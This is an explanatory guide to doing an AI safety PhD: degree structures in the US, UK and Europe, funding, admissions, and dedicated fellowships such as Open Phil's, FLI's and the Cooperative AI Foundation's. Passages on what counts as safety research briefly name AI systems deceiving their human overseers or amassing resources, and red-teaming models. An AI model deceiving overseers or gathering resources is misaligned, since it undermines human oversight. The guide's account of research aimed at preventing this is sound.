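# Doctoral training and PhD fellowships in AI safety

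## What is a PhD, and what does it mean to do one in AI safety?

A PhD, short for Doctor of Philosophy, is a research degree and normally the highest degree a university awards. To earn one, a student carries out original research, writes it up as a thesis (often called a dissertation in the US) and defends it in front of examiners. A few British universities call the degree a DPhil. Most students take three to seven years, and most, at least in the sciences, receive a modest income while they work.

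AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, especially advanced ones, from causing serious harm. A thesis in this field may be technical, studying the AI systems themselves, or it may be in AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI.

A PhD in AI safety is usually a PhD in computer science, statistics, philosophy or politics with a thesis on safety, since almost no university offers a degree with "AI safety" in its title. The home department sets the courses and exams and usually provides the funding, and safety students go through the same stages as its other students.

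### The American route

An American PhD usually starts with a year or two of taking courses and exploring research. Stanford's computer science department, for example, sets a date for nearly every step in its *Doctor of Philosophy* rules. New students spend the first year working with one to three professors in turn and attending lectures in which the faculty describe their research. By the end of that year, each student should have chosen a permanent advisor, the professor who supervises the PhD. Many other American departments don't rotate students this way, and a professor already has a particular applicant in mind before the department makes an offer.

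Alongside their research, students need a B+ or better in three breadth courses from different areas, which range from mathematical foundations to "people and society". Some of the options would suit a safety student well, such as the courses on machine learning from human preferences, trustworthy machine learning, and the law and policy of AI.

Students take the qualifying exam, which tests how well they know the area of their intended thesis, by the end of the third year. The department allows two attempts, and a second failure is by default grounds for dismissal. A student who passes forms a reading committee (the advisor and at least two other readers) and presents a thesis proposal to it in private by the spring of the fourth year. The proposal covers the problem, previous work on it, the student's own early results and a timetable for the rest. During those four years the student must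 also work as a course assistant for the equivalent of two half-time appointments. The final oral defence is a public talk of about an hour, followed by up to three hours of private questioning.

According to Stanford's *PhD* requirements page, students take five to six years on average. The formal thesis plan can wait until year four, but students do research from their first months, and a computer science thesis often combines papers its author has already published. The late deadline means that an American student can arrive without a topic and turn to safety in the second or third year if the advisor agrees.

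### The UK and continental Europe

A British PhD leaves out most of the taught phase but has stricter entry requirements. Applicants to Oxford's *DPhil in Computer Science* need either a four-year undergraduate degree or a three-year one plus a master's. They submit a research proposal or statement, and the department expects them to know the recent work of their proposed supervisor (the usual British word for advisor). Only applicants who meet the academic standard and interest a supervisor get an interview of around half an hour. Matching students with supervisors, which takes up to a year at Stanford, therefore largely happens before admission. The department makes the final allocation, however, and warns that it cannot always give students the supervisor they requested.

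The student then goes straight into research. New students at Oxford start on probationary status and normally apply by their fourth term to transfer to full doctoral status, based on written work. A second assessment follows within nine terms, by the end of the third year. At both stages, two assessors other than the supervisor normally interview the student. The thesis can be at most 250 pages and is due within four years of admission. The student defends it before two examiners in an oral exam called a viva.

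In much of continental Europe, a PhD in computer science is a job with an employer, a salary and duties that may include teaching and administration as well as the thesis. Informatics Europe, an association of university computer science departments, has compared the arrangements country by country. German universities typically hire doctoral candidates as research associates on three-year contracts, which they can renew for up to three more years. Dutch universities do much the same, with four years as the standard. A French doctoral contract lasts at least three years and can be extended by one year in special cases.

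One exception to the pattern is the doctoral programme that Germany's Max Planck research institutes describe in *Program Structure*. Its students take courses and pass a qualifying exam before the dissertation phase, much as they would in the United States.

Students interested in safety have to choose a problem and supervisor earlier in the European model than in the American one. A student who has already done both loses little by going to Europe and may finish a year or two sooner, but one who is still unsure is probably better off in an American program. Many European posts are also funded by a professor's grant for a specific project. If that project isn't about safety, the student has to do safety work on the side or persuade the professor to allow it.

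### What an advisor does

The advisor teaches the student, assesses their work and often pays them. At Stanford, the advisor is responsible for ensuring that the student's plan of study is adequate, decides whether the research is making satisfactory progress, and sits on the committee that signs the final draft of the dissertation. Most students at Oxford can expect to see their supervisor about every two weeks. In AI, the advisor is also listed as an author on most of the student's papers, usually last, and readers assume that the student did most of the work.

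PhD students' freedom to choose their research varies widely. Some advisors assign projects and others let students propose their own, and university rules don't determine which kind a student will get. A student can write a safety thesis under an advisor in another field, such as robotics or statistics, as long as the advisor agrees and knows enough to judge it. The student can also work with a safety advisor, meaning one whose own research includes AI safety.

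Choosing an advisor from outside the department is possible but awkward. Stanford lets computer science students choose one elsewhere in the university only if they add a co-advisor from computer science. Oxford allows an outside supervisor in exceptional circumstances, and also requires a second supervisor from within the department. Stanford students who dislike their advisor can switch, though the department does not want anyone to go long without one after the first year.

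### Where the money comes from

Doctoral students usually live on money from one or more of three sources. An advisor can hire them as research assistants on a grant, the department can pay them to teach, or they can win a fellowship. A fellowship is awarded to a specific person, is not tied to the advisor's grant, and usually covers tuition, research costs or a stipend (a yearly living allowance).

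The mix of funding sources depends heavily on the subject. The figures below come from *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, a survey table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the US government's statistical agency for science. They give the percentage of 2024 US doctorate recipients who named each source as their main one.

| Field | Research assistantship or traineeship | Teaching | Fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant | Own resources | Employer or other |
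|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 57.7 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 15.8 | 63.1 | 15.4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Social sciences | 15.4 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| Humanities | 2.1 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 3.4 |

A technical safety student in computer science will most likely depend on an advisor's grant, which pays for work on a particular subject. If the advisor has no money for safety, the student must either work on the grant's subject or get funding elsewhere, such as from a fellowship. Only about one computer science PhD graduate in seven had a fellowship as their main source of funding. Graduates on temporary visas, who made up more than half of the total, depended more heavily on assistantships, with 63.8% relying mainly on them and 11.4% on fellowships.

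Students of politics or philosophy, where much governance work happens, are in a different position. Hardly anyone in the humanities lives on a professor's grant. They teach, or hold a fellowship, or pay their own way, which gives them more say over the topic and often less time for it. (The table's categories are broad, it should be said. "Humanities" takes in history and literature as well as philosophy.)

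In the UK, the national research funding agency, UKRI, gives public money for PhDs to universities rather than directly to students. Each place a university offers with this money is called a studentship and usually lasts three to four years. For 2026/27, a studentship provides at least £21,805 a year for living costs (£23,805 in London) plus £5,238 towards fees, according to Prospects' careers-advice page *Research Council funding*. Outside London, the living-cost payment is a little over £1,800 a month. That is enough to live on in Oxford without much to spare, as the university estimates that a single student will spend £1,405 to £2,105 a month.

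### What counts as AI safety research

PhD theses in AI safety can cover a variety of topics. A student might study red teaming, which is deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. Stephen Casper, who held a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote a 2023 paper on red teaming language models from scratch, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the results on its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page. Another thesis might ask where current training methods fail. Casper and two other fellows, one in Zurich and one in Cambridge, worked together on a long paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In a politics department, a student might ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to an agreement on AI.

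People disagree about whether some borderline research counts as AI safety, so funders have to decide what to include. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, has supported PhD students since 2021 and uses the term "AI existential safety research". It defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically" curtails humanity's potential, such as human extinction.

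Qualifying work can analyze the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and which research could make it less likely. It can also be technical research that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. The institute's examples of technical work include ensuring that AI systems do not have objectives that reward deceiving their human overseers or amassing resources, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattack. Building benchmarks that make it easier for other researchers to work on the important problems also qualifies.

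Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, counts as existential safety research to the extent that it helps people work out whether a system could cause a catastrophe in situations unlike those it has encountered so far. If two students used the same tools on the same model, one to make it run faster and the other to predict when it might become dangerous, only the second would clearly qualify.

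Research on preventing self-driving cars from crashing, or on preventing software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, does not automatically qualify for the fellowship. The institute calls this work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Research that makes AI systems more capable in general does not automatically qualify either. Any of these can qualify if the researcher has "a coherent plan" for generalizing the work and applying it to existential risk.

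This is a sensible place to draw the line, because the same technique can serve very different ends, but the line is hard to enforce. An applicant who writes well can attach a plan to almost any machine learning project. The papers on the institute's page range widely. Several come from the lab of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and they include studies of political bias in language models and of how content moderation differs between countries. It takes some argument to connect those studies to human extinction. But they are only weak evidence of how the institute judges applications, because they come from a former fellow's lab.

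AI safety in the wider sense of research to prevent serious harm includes much that the institute leaves out. A thesis on how AI might help criminals attack hospitals would count, whether or not such attacks threatened humanity's survival. The distinction matters to students mainly when they apply for funding, because one funder may consider a project good safety research while another considers it ineligible.

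### The alternatives to a PhD

People can do AI safety research without enrolling in a PhD. The best-paid alternative is usually a job at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Safety researchers there can work directly on the newest systems, but they answer to an employer with products to sell. Safety nonprofits employ people to do the same kind of research. One of the better known is METR, which measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own.

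Short research programmes such as MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program last a few months and are not part of a degree. They pair each participant with an experienced mentor and pay them while they carry out a project. Independent researchers have no institution behind them. They live on savings or a grant from a charitable fund and choose their own questions. This route offers the most freedom, but nobody is obliged to read their work or tell them when it has gone wrong. The options are a little different in governance, where think tanks and government departments do much of the hiring.

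People often combine these routes. A student may do a short programme before applying for a PhD and spend a summer at a lab during the PhD. Some leave before finishing because the lab offers them a job.

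## How do students come to work on AI safety, and how do they get admitted?

Students come to a safety thesis in roughly four ways. Some do a short research programme or an internship first, then apply for a PhD with a safety topic already chosen. Some begin a PhD on another subject and switch. Others apply to join a professor who runs a safety group. In the UK, a student can also enter a doctoral training centre, which admits a class of students each year to work on a shared theme and trains them partly together.

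It is hard to say how common each route is, because official statistics sort doctorates by field and AI safety is not one of the fields. A student who moved from computer vision to interpretability in the third year looks the same in the data as one who arrived with a safety proposal. The UK centres are a partial exception, because some publish their intake sizes, which are small.

### Arriving with a topic, or finding one later

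In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Bilal Chughtai (2024) described taking the first of these routes. He applied after a safety research programme and about a year of technical safety work, and received several good offers. The guide is mainly for people finishing MATS or ARENA (a course in the engineering skills that safety research needs) who have no firm plans.

A programme like MATS gives applicants the evidence that admissions committees want, namely a piece of research and a letter from an established researcher who supervised it. Chughtai warns that people without these may struggle to get an offer from a good department.

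Applicants who want to join an existing safety group have few universities to choose from. In the comments under Chughtai's guide, a software engineer asked where to apply. A commenter replied that Berkeley had historically had the most people thinking about existential safety and that Toronto was especially strong. The commenter also suggested that the Boston universities were better than the engineer thought, partly because of their active student groups, and advised choosing by advisor more than by university. Few professors work on safety, so these groups have few openings in any year.

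Switching to AI safety partway through a PhD is easiest in the American system, because students propose their thesis late. Chughtai points out that a student whose department has nobody interested in safety can visit another university's lab or work for a while from a city with a large safety community, such as Berkeley, Boston or London.

Some British programmes also leave the choice of topic open for a while. The University of Oxford's *Statistics and Machine Learning (EPSRC CDT)* page describes a course run jointly with Imperial College London, in which students do two small projects in their first year. They start their main project about nine months in, and can devise it themselves with a supervisor's help.

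### Doctoral training centres in the UK

SAINTS, at the University of York, is the centre with the clearest safety remit. According to the university's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* page, the centre accepts graduates in law, philosophy and sociology as well as computer science, and runs a programming bootcamp for those who need one. It may therefore suit some governance theses too. Its research is on assuring the safety of autonomous systems throughout their working lives, which is closer to the engineering tradition of certifying machines than to the Future of Life Institute's focus on existential safety. The university aims to admit about 12 students a year and 60 in all.

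SAINTS also reverses the usual British order by not requiring a supervisor or a research proposal at first. Applicants fill in a form and write an expression of interest that fits one of the centre's themes, and academics assess it without seeing their names. Those who get through go to York for group discussions and an interview. Entry for autumn 2026 has closed, and the competition for 2027 opens in November or December 2026.

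Edinburgh has a centre for responsible and trustworthy natural language processing (software that handles human language). The University of Edinburgh's *Call for Studentship Applications* (2025) set a deadline of 7 January 2026 for students starting that September. Both centres belong to a group that UKRI agreed to fund for five yearly classes, starting in 2024–25. Unless the government renews the funding, their last students will start in 2028.

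King's College London and Imperial used to run a centre in safe and trusted AI. Its fifth class, of 20 students, started in October 2023, and by 2025 the centre was advertising a single studentship attached to another project. King's now has a successor, a doctoral programme in "Safe, Trusted and Responsible" AI that draws on its law and digital humanities departments as well as computer science.

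Oxford's centre for autonomous machines and systems (AIMS) mostly covers machine learning and robotics, but it has one place specifically in AI safety. The University of Oxford's *Industry studentships* page advertises it as a fully funded four-year doctorate in technical AI governance and safety, with one supervisor from machine learning and one from policy. Possible problems include how to verify the computation used to train a model and how outsiders could audit a system without seeing private data. Applications close on 27 January 2027. AIMS's final class starts in 2028, according to UKRI's *Doctoral focal award investments* page.

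Stephen McAleese, commenting on Chughtai's guide, listed five UK centres worth trying and put their acceptance rate at about 10%. Three of the five do not specialise in safety: the Oxford and Imperial statistics centre, Oxford's centre in the fundamentals of AI and Bristol's centre in practice-oriented AI. All three are recruiting for 2027, but a student there would have to find a supervisor willing to take on a safety topic. British students at several of these centres may qualify for *TechExpert*, a government scheme that adds up to £10,000 a year to the stipends of 500 doctoral students.

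### The application, step by step

Most American departments close applications in December for entry the following autumn. For 2027 entry, the deadline is 3 December 2026 for NYU's PhD in Data Science and 15 December 2026 for computer science at Vanderbilt University.

Applicants first decide whom to work with by reading recent papers and finding professors whose interests match their own, and they name some of them in the application. Chughtai considers emailing these professors optional and advises against sending generic emails. A professor's support probably matters less at departments like Stanford's, where students choose an advisor after they arrive. In the UK, according to one commenter, admission to a PhD funded by a professor's grant depends almost entirely on that professor's opinion, whereas training centres give more weight to grades.

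Applicants normally need three letters of recommendation. Chughtai advises asking for them as early as possible and having substitutes in mind. The best letters come from people who have supervised the applicant's research, but most recent graduates don't have three such supervisors. A commenter who had received several late requests suggested that applicants help each writer by providing notes on specific things they did together and what those things demonstrate. Applicants could instead offer a rough first draft, as long as the drafts don't all look alike. Filling in the online forms early, up to the point where they ask for referees, also gives the writers as much time as possible.

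The statement of purpose is an essay about the applicant's interests, past research and preferred advisors. Chughtai suggests asking a language model to point out the obvious flaws in a draft. Some departments also offer help. At NYU, current PhD students will give one round of written feedback to applicants who ask between 23 October and 6 November 2026, if there are enough volunteers.

Chughtai estimates that application fees are around $80 per university, so ten applications cost about $800. Some departments waive the fee, and Vanderbilt's waiver deadline is two weeks before its final application deadline.

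Commenters disagreed about how many applications to send. One argued that nearly all the work goes into the first, so anyone applying to one department should apply to many. Another, who had applied in chemistry, tailored each statement to the department and did well, while better-qualified acquaintances who spent less time on each application got more rejections. Both could be right, because a safety applicant can reuse most of the essay but has to rewrite the part about advisors each time, and that part probably matters most to a professor deciding whom to take on.

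British projects can run on a much shorter calendar. Oxford Brookes University's *Intrinsically-aligned machine learning* (2026) advertised a three-year funded PhD on a set topic. It appeared on 1 May and closed on 22 May, for a start on 14 September. Someone who misses the December round in America can still apply to projects like this.

### How hard it is to get in

The best admissions figures cover computing as a whole. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* data for 2025, from its yearly survey of computing departments, include 47,267 PhD applications to 125 departments and 5,955 offers from 141. That is an average of about 378 applications and 42 offers per department, or roughly 11 offers for every 100 applications. Dividing the total offers by the total applications would overstate the odds, because more departments reported offers than applications. The rate is about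 14 in 100 for domestic applicants and 10 in 100 for international ones.

These odds are per application, and most people send several. Machine learning programmes are probably harder to get into than average, since Chughtai already called them "very competitive" in 2024, but the survey doesn't list them separately.

Competition for doctoral places has grown quickly. At the 63 departments that the Computing Research Association follows from year to year, applications rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025. Meanwhile, the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that the number of new doctoral students fell by 12.8%, from 3,419 in 2024 to 2,982 in 2025, across all departments that reported in both years.

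### Funding cuts and visas in 2025 and 2026

Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, reported that 55 leading American research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than for the year before, across all subjects. It was the second large drop in a row. International applications fell by 21%, while domestic ones rose by 3%.

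Miller and Smith, vice presidents of the Association of American Universities, mainly blame disruptions to federal research funding. Since the start of 2025, government agencies have cancelled grants they had already awarded and slowed new ones. Admitting a student commits a department to five or six years of support, which it is reluctant to promise on a grant that could be cancelled. Some universities now let departments admit only as many students as they have secure funding for, and some have paused doctoral admissions altogether. Supporting current students who lost their grants also uses money that would have gone to new students.

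Others read the same figures differently. The College Fix's *Ph.D. admissions fell 15% over past year as international applications drop* quoted Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars, who thought the fall was mainly caused by the loss of international students. Layton considered it "not yet a concern" because the job market hadn't absorbed earlier graduates. Marguerite Bowling, a Heritage Foundation spokesperson, suggested that better jobs might be drawing people away from PhDs and also pointed to a fall in student visas issued.

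Miller and Smith's association represents the universities that want the money back, so it has an interest in blaming the cuts. But the cuts, unlike a drop in foreign applicants or a better job market, would explain why universities also admitted fewer domestic students in a year when more of them applied.

Visas seem to have affected who applied more than who came, at least in 2025. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of 2025 International Student Admissions* found that international doctoral students accepted offers at a steady or rising rate that autumn, although only 17% of the 433 institutions it surveyed replied. Visa problems were the leading reason students gave for turning down a place. By the following year, the council's *Has the Graduate School Collapse Begun?* described students as wary of studying in the United States at all.

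For a safety applicant, the effect depends on nationality. Americans face fewer places and slightly more domestic competition. Applicants from abroad may face fewer rivals than in 2025, but they need a visa and are competing for places that depend on the same shrinking grants. There are a few signs of steadier conditions for 2027. Georgetown University promises a "normal admissions cycle", with financial aid, on its *Ph.D. in Computer Science* page, though a department would not have needed to announce this a few years ago.

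### Is it worth applying anyway?

Chughtai argues that people who aren't sure they want a PhD should still apply if they have no better plan and think it reasonably likely that they will want one, that research is their best way to contribute, and that they will want to work on safety. Applying takes some time and money, but the academic calendar is so rigid that not applying means waiting another year. Someone who missed the December 2024 round, for a September 2025 start, would have to wait until September 2026 to begin. If an applicant's views change or a job turns up in the meantime, they can still turn down an offer, and Chughtai adds that students who start can always leave.

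He also found applying useful in itself, because writing the statement forced him to work out his interests and he had good conversations with professors. He was unsure about doing a PhD when he applied and became more convinced over the following year.

Applying can take substantial time. Chughtai estimates at least a few days of full-time work, and up to a few weeks for a careful application to many places. One commenter asked two chatbots, which estimated that a single application takes roughly 40 to 60 hours spread over four to six weeks. Others thought this was far too high, including one who had applied to machine learning PhDs in two weeks and received an offer.

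Getting three strong research references is harder than finding time to apply, because the references depend on months of earlier research. Applying therefore takes little extra work for someone who has just finished a programme like MATS and has a mentor ready to write a reference. Someone who hasn't done any supervised research would need to do some first, and would probably be better off spending the few weeks an application takes on finding a project.

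The odds have also worsened since 2024. Ten applications with independent 11% chances would give about a 69% chance of at least one offer. But every department sees the same letters and record, so the results are correlated, and strong applicants will do better than 69% and weak ones much worse. Applicants who treat a PhD as a backup may get no offers, so they would benefit from having another option.

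Chughtai's advice to wait until September before deciding can hurt other people. Many American universities ask for an answer to a funded offer by 15 April. If a student declines before then, the department can offer the place to someone else. A student who accepts and then withdraws in August usually leaves the place empty, and the advisor may have turned other students away. Chughtai does recommend telling the advisor in advance that this might happen. He also cautions that leaving a PhD early can upset an advisor and reflect badly on others in the safety community, which is a bigger worry when departments are admitting fewer students and few professors work on safety.

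## Who pays for a PhD in AI safety, and what do the fellowships change?

Most PhD students writing a thesis on AI safety are funded the same way as other students in their department, which in American computer science usually means through an advisor's grant. A few dozen have instead held PhD fellowships created specifically for AI safety. These programs have always been small, and none of the main ones is offering new students a stipend for 2027.

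The table below covers the schemes open to students at many universities, with Google's general fellowship for comparison.

| Scheme | Classes | PhD fellows | What each fellow gets | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2018–2022 | 40 or 41, from over 1,100 applicants in the first four years | Tuition, $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research each year, up to the fifth year of the PhD | No class since 2022 |
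| Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship | 2022–2026 | 17 | The same yearly amounts for five years | Paused |
| US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship | 2025–2026 | 5 | The same as the Buterin fellowship | Paused |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship | 2023–24 | Unknown | One year: $75,000 stipend and $75,000 for computing and research | No later round |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 2025 onwards | 14 in 2026, from 240 applicants | For 2027: $7,000 for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing, no tuition or stipend | Open until 20 December 2026 |
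| Google PhD Fellowship (AI and computer science in general) | 2026 class | 148 | Research funding, computing and mentorship | Winners announced 12 November 2026 |

The Open Phil fellowship and the Future of Life Institute's two PhD schemes have together supported 58 students over nine years, five of whom held two awards. Google picked 148 fellows in its 2026 class alone (Yeh, 2026, *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows*).

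### The Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 to 2022

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, ran the earliest of these schemes, for current and incoming PhD students in machine learning. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) invited applications for what became the final class. The fellowship offered a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs, for up to five years with a chance of renewal.

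Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. It gave fellows "a broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research would be most valuable. It also wanted the fellows to become a community, and planned gatherings once or twice a year.

The figures below come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* pages for 2018 through 2022. The last two columns are calculated by division.

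| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total award | Share chosen | Award per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | $1,245,000 | under 3.9% | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | $2,325,000 | under 4.6% | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | $2,300,000 | under 2.7% | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | 1.0% | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 | – | $167,000 |

The 2021 row is probably wrong. Open Philanthropy's page gives four fellows and $1,000,000 in its text but profiles five people. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists five fellows and $1,300,000 in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021). The extra $300,000 is about what one more fellow would cost. With five fellows and the higher total, the share of applicants chosen rises to about 1.3% and the award per fellow to $260,000.

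Either way, it was much harder to win than a PhD place, and most of the applicants had already won one of those.

The stipend and research money come to $250,000 over five years, before any tuition, but the average award was about $220,000. Most fellows were partway through their degrees. GradFund, a funding-advice service at Rutgers University, noted that the money ran to the end of the fifth year, so a student who won in the third year had only two or three years left to fund. Adam Gleave, a 2022 fellow, was already in his fifth year.

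The 2022 average is also low because Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of those fellows equally with the Future of Life Institute. Counting each of the five as half a fellow raises the average to about $216,000 per fellow, which is close to the average for the whole scheme.

Open Philanthropy's list of *Open Phil AI Fellowship* grants stops at the 2022 class. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have announced an end to the fellowship, and no public explanation has appeared. One possible reason is that another funder was offering nearly the same thing, so Open Philanthropy decided to spend its money elsewhere. In autumn 2021 the Future of Life Institute launched a fellowship with the same stipend, research money and 29 October deadline. But Open Philanthropy could also have been disappointed with the results, or preferred quicker ways of training people, and there is no evidence to decide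 between these explanations.

### The Buterin fellowships and their pause

The Future of Life Institute's fellowship is named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge amount of it as a publicity stunt, and he gave part of it to the Institute in 2021, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires*.

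*Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, described the fellowship as one for people about to start a PhD, which made it different from Open Philanthropy's. The Future of Life Institute also paid shortlisted applicants' application fees at up to five universities and invited them to a session about research groups they could join. The fellowship could therefore help students get into a PhD program as well as pay for it.

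Existing students could apply too, but only if they "would not otherwise have funding" for work on AI existential safety. Outside the US, UK and Canada, the Institute adjusts the stipend to local conditions. In the UK, the full $40,000 stipend would be worth about £30,000 at $1.33 to the pound, over a third more than the minimum public studentship outside London.

The first class was the largest. Jones (2022) reported in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* that a panel of 25 academics had chosen eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications. That is roughly one in eleven, a far higher acceptance rate than Open Philanthropy's. The Future of Life Institute now lists two PhD fellows in each of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 classes and three in 2026. One of those three, Yawen Duan, was previously listed as a 2023 fellow at Cambridge and is now at Oxford.

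Governance students have a separate scheme with the same funding. The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page lists three fellows for 2025 and two for 2026, at King's College London, Johns Hopkins, Southern Denmark, Cambridge and Oxford. The subject is narrow, but theses could still cover whether lessons from nuclear cooperation apply to AI, which institutions would suit the two countries best, or what third countries could do to lower the risk. Students working on other governance topics, such as European regulation, have no equivalent scheme.

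Neither scheme is accepting applications this autumn. The Future of Life Institute has paused all three of its fellowship programmes, including the postdoctoral one, to "reassess its direction for the future", according to its *Fellowships* page. It has given no date for reopening.

The Institute has not explained what prompted the review. Buterin has publicly distanced himself from its political work. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reported his view that large political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash, and that his earlier donation did not mean he agreed with the Institute's current stance. Nothing public connects this to the pause on the fellowships that bear his name.

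### OpenAI's one-year fellowship

In December 2023 OpenAI offered graduate students far more per year than either charity had. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on keeping superhuman AI systems safe. Most of the money was for grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants did not need experience in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

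A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, not OpenAI.

In return, OpenAI asked only for a short email each quarter and public results at the end. It hoped to continue after the first year "if this goes well", but it dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and no second round seems to have followed. OpenAI's current scheme for outside safety researchers is a placement of about five months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), and a student cannot fund a degree with it.

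A single year of funding can pay for one ambitious project with expensive computing, but the student still needs another funder for the other four years, and that funding is usually tied to a particular subject.

### What a student can apply for now

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity concerned with how AI systems behave when several of them interact, runs the only dedicated scheme in the table that is still open. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, it chose 14 people from 240 applications (5.8%) in 2026, after applications rose 35% from the year before. All 14 received yearly budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing. Those ranked in the top 1% of applicants, or about two or three people, became "Scholars" and could also get up to $40,000 a year in living expenses for up to three years.

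The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* no longer covers living expenses. It offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants and travel to the Foundation's events. Applicants can be anywhere in the world, and they need to submit a CV, a two-page research proposal and short answers to a few questions by 20 December 2026. The fellowship lasts a year, and fellows can extend it if their work stays on topic and the Foundation has the money.

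Other funding exists, but little of it is specifically for safety. The company Mace AI is funding one doctoral student to work on interpretability and safety at the University of Virginia (UVA School of Data Science, *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*, 2026). In the UK, some training centres fund places that suit safety students, including Oxford's centre in technical AI governance.

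General fellowships are more plentiful. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship goes to students across the sciences, and Annie Ulichney, a Berkeley statistics student and 2026 Cooperative AI fellow, already holds one. Google's is the largest in the table, at $13 million for 2026. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research* that the sum supports recipients "including" the 148 new fellows, so it comes to at most $88,000 per new fellow, and less if it also supports others. Google sorts applicants into 11 research areas, so a safety student competes with people working on subjects such as programming languages and software security.

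### How a fellowship loosens the grant's hold

An advisor with a medical imaging grant has promised the granting agency results on medical imaging, so they may turn down a thesis on deception in language models even if they are sympathetic to it.

A fellowship makes it easier for a PhD student to work on an unusual topic, because the advisor hasn't promised a funder any particular work from that student. Supervising the topic takes some of the advisor's time but little else. The student can also change advisors without losing their income, and applicants with a fellowship may be easier to admit.

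This only works if the award covers living costs. A student with the 2027 Cooperative AI award still depends on an advisor's grant, a teaching post or a department for rent and food, so whoever paid for the student before has just as much say over the topic. The $7,000 can buy computing that the advisor's grant would not cover, which may be enough for a side project. The award suits students who have already chosen a topic and need money for equipment or travel.

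Even when a student has a stipend, the university or advisor often controls the money for computing. OpenAI tried to avoid this by paying the research half of its fellowship directly to students where it could, so that they could decide how to use it. That half was $75,000, compared with the $10,000 a year for research that Open Philanthropy or the Future of Life Institute provided.

Fellowship money still has conditions. The Future of Life Institute only funds work that meets its definition of existential safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on problems among several AI agents, and generally does not consider research on aligning one AI system with one person, which is what many people mean by alignment. A fellow whose interests shift toward that research risks losing the extension. The practical gain for students is that they can choose a funder that focuses on safety.

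A fellowship can't make an advisor knowledgeable about safety or change what the student needs to graduate and find a job. The advisor still judges the work, and conferences still decide what to publish. Even a student with complete financial freedom has good reason to choose safety questions that other machine learning researchers will recognise as good research, and to avoid stranger ones.

Open Philanthropy gave fellows the most freedom, and its early choices were correspondingly broad. The 2018 class included Noam Brown, who had built a program that beat top professionals at poker, and the 2019 class included Aidan Gomez, who researched ways of scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Work like Gomez's would not automatically qualify under the Future of Life Institute's rules.

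None of the seven fellows' profiles from 2018 mentions aligning AI with human values or preferences, although three describe work on making systems safe, reliable or understandable. In 2022, seven of the eleven profiles use the word "align" in some form. Alignment was becoming a more common subject in those years, and by 2022 a funder that required work on alignment was paying half the cost of five fellows, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that the fellowship drew people into safety. The profiles also date from the start of each award, so they show who was selected but little about how the money affected their research.

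### Would these students have had funding anyway?

The obvious objection to funding PhDs at Stanford or Berkeley is that the students would have had funding anyway. Anyone in the top 3% of a fellowship's applicants would have had little trouble getting a funded place.

The objection is largely right about the degree itself. Of the 41 people whom Open Philanthropy profiled, 35 were already enrolled in a PhD and only six were about to start one. Some had other awards, including Lydia Liu in the 2019 class, who held a Microsoft fellowship, and Clare Lyle in the 2020 class, who was at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. Bergal's call for applications expressly welcomed students who already had funding. Probably few of these people would have left academia without the money.

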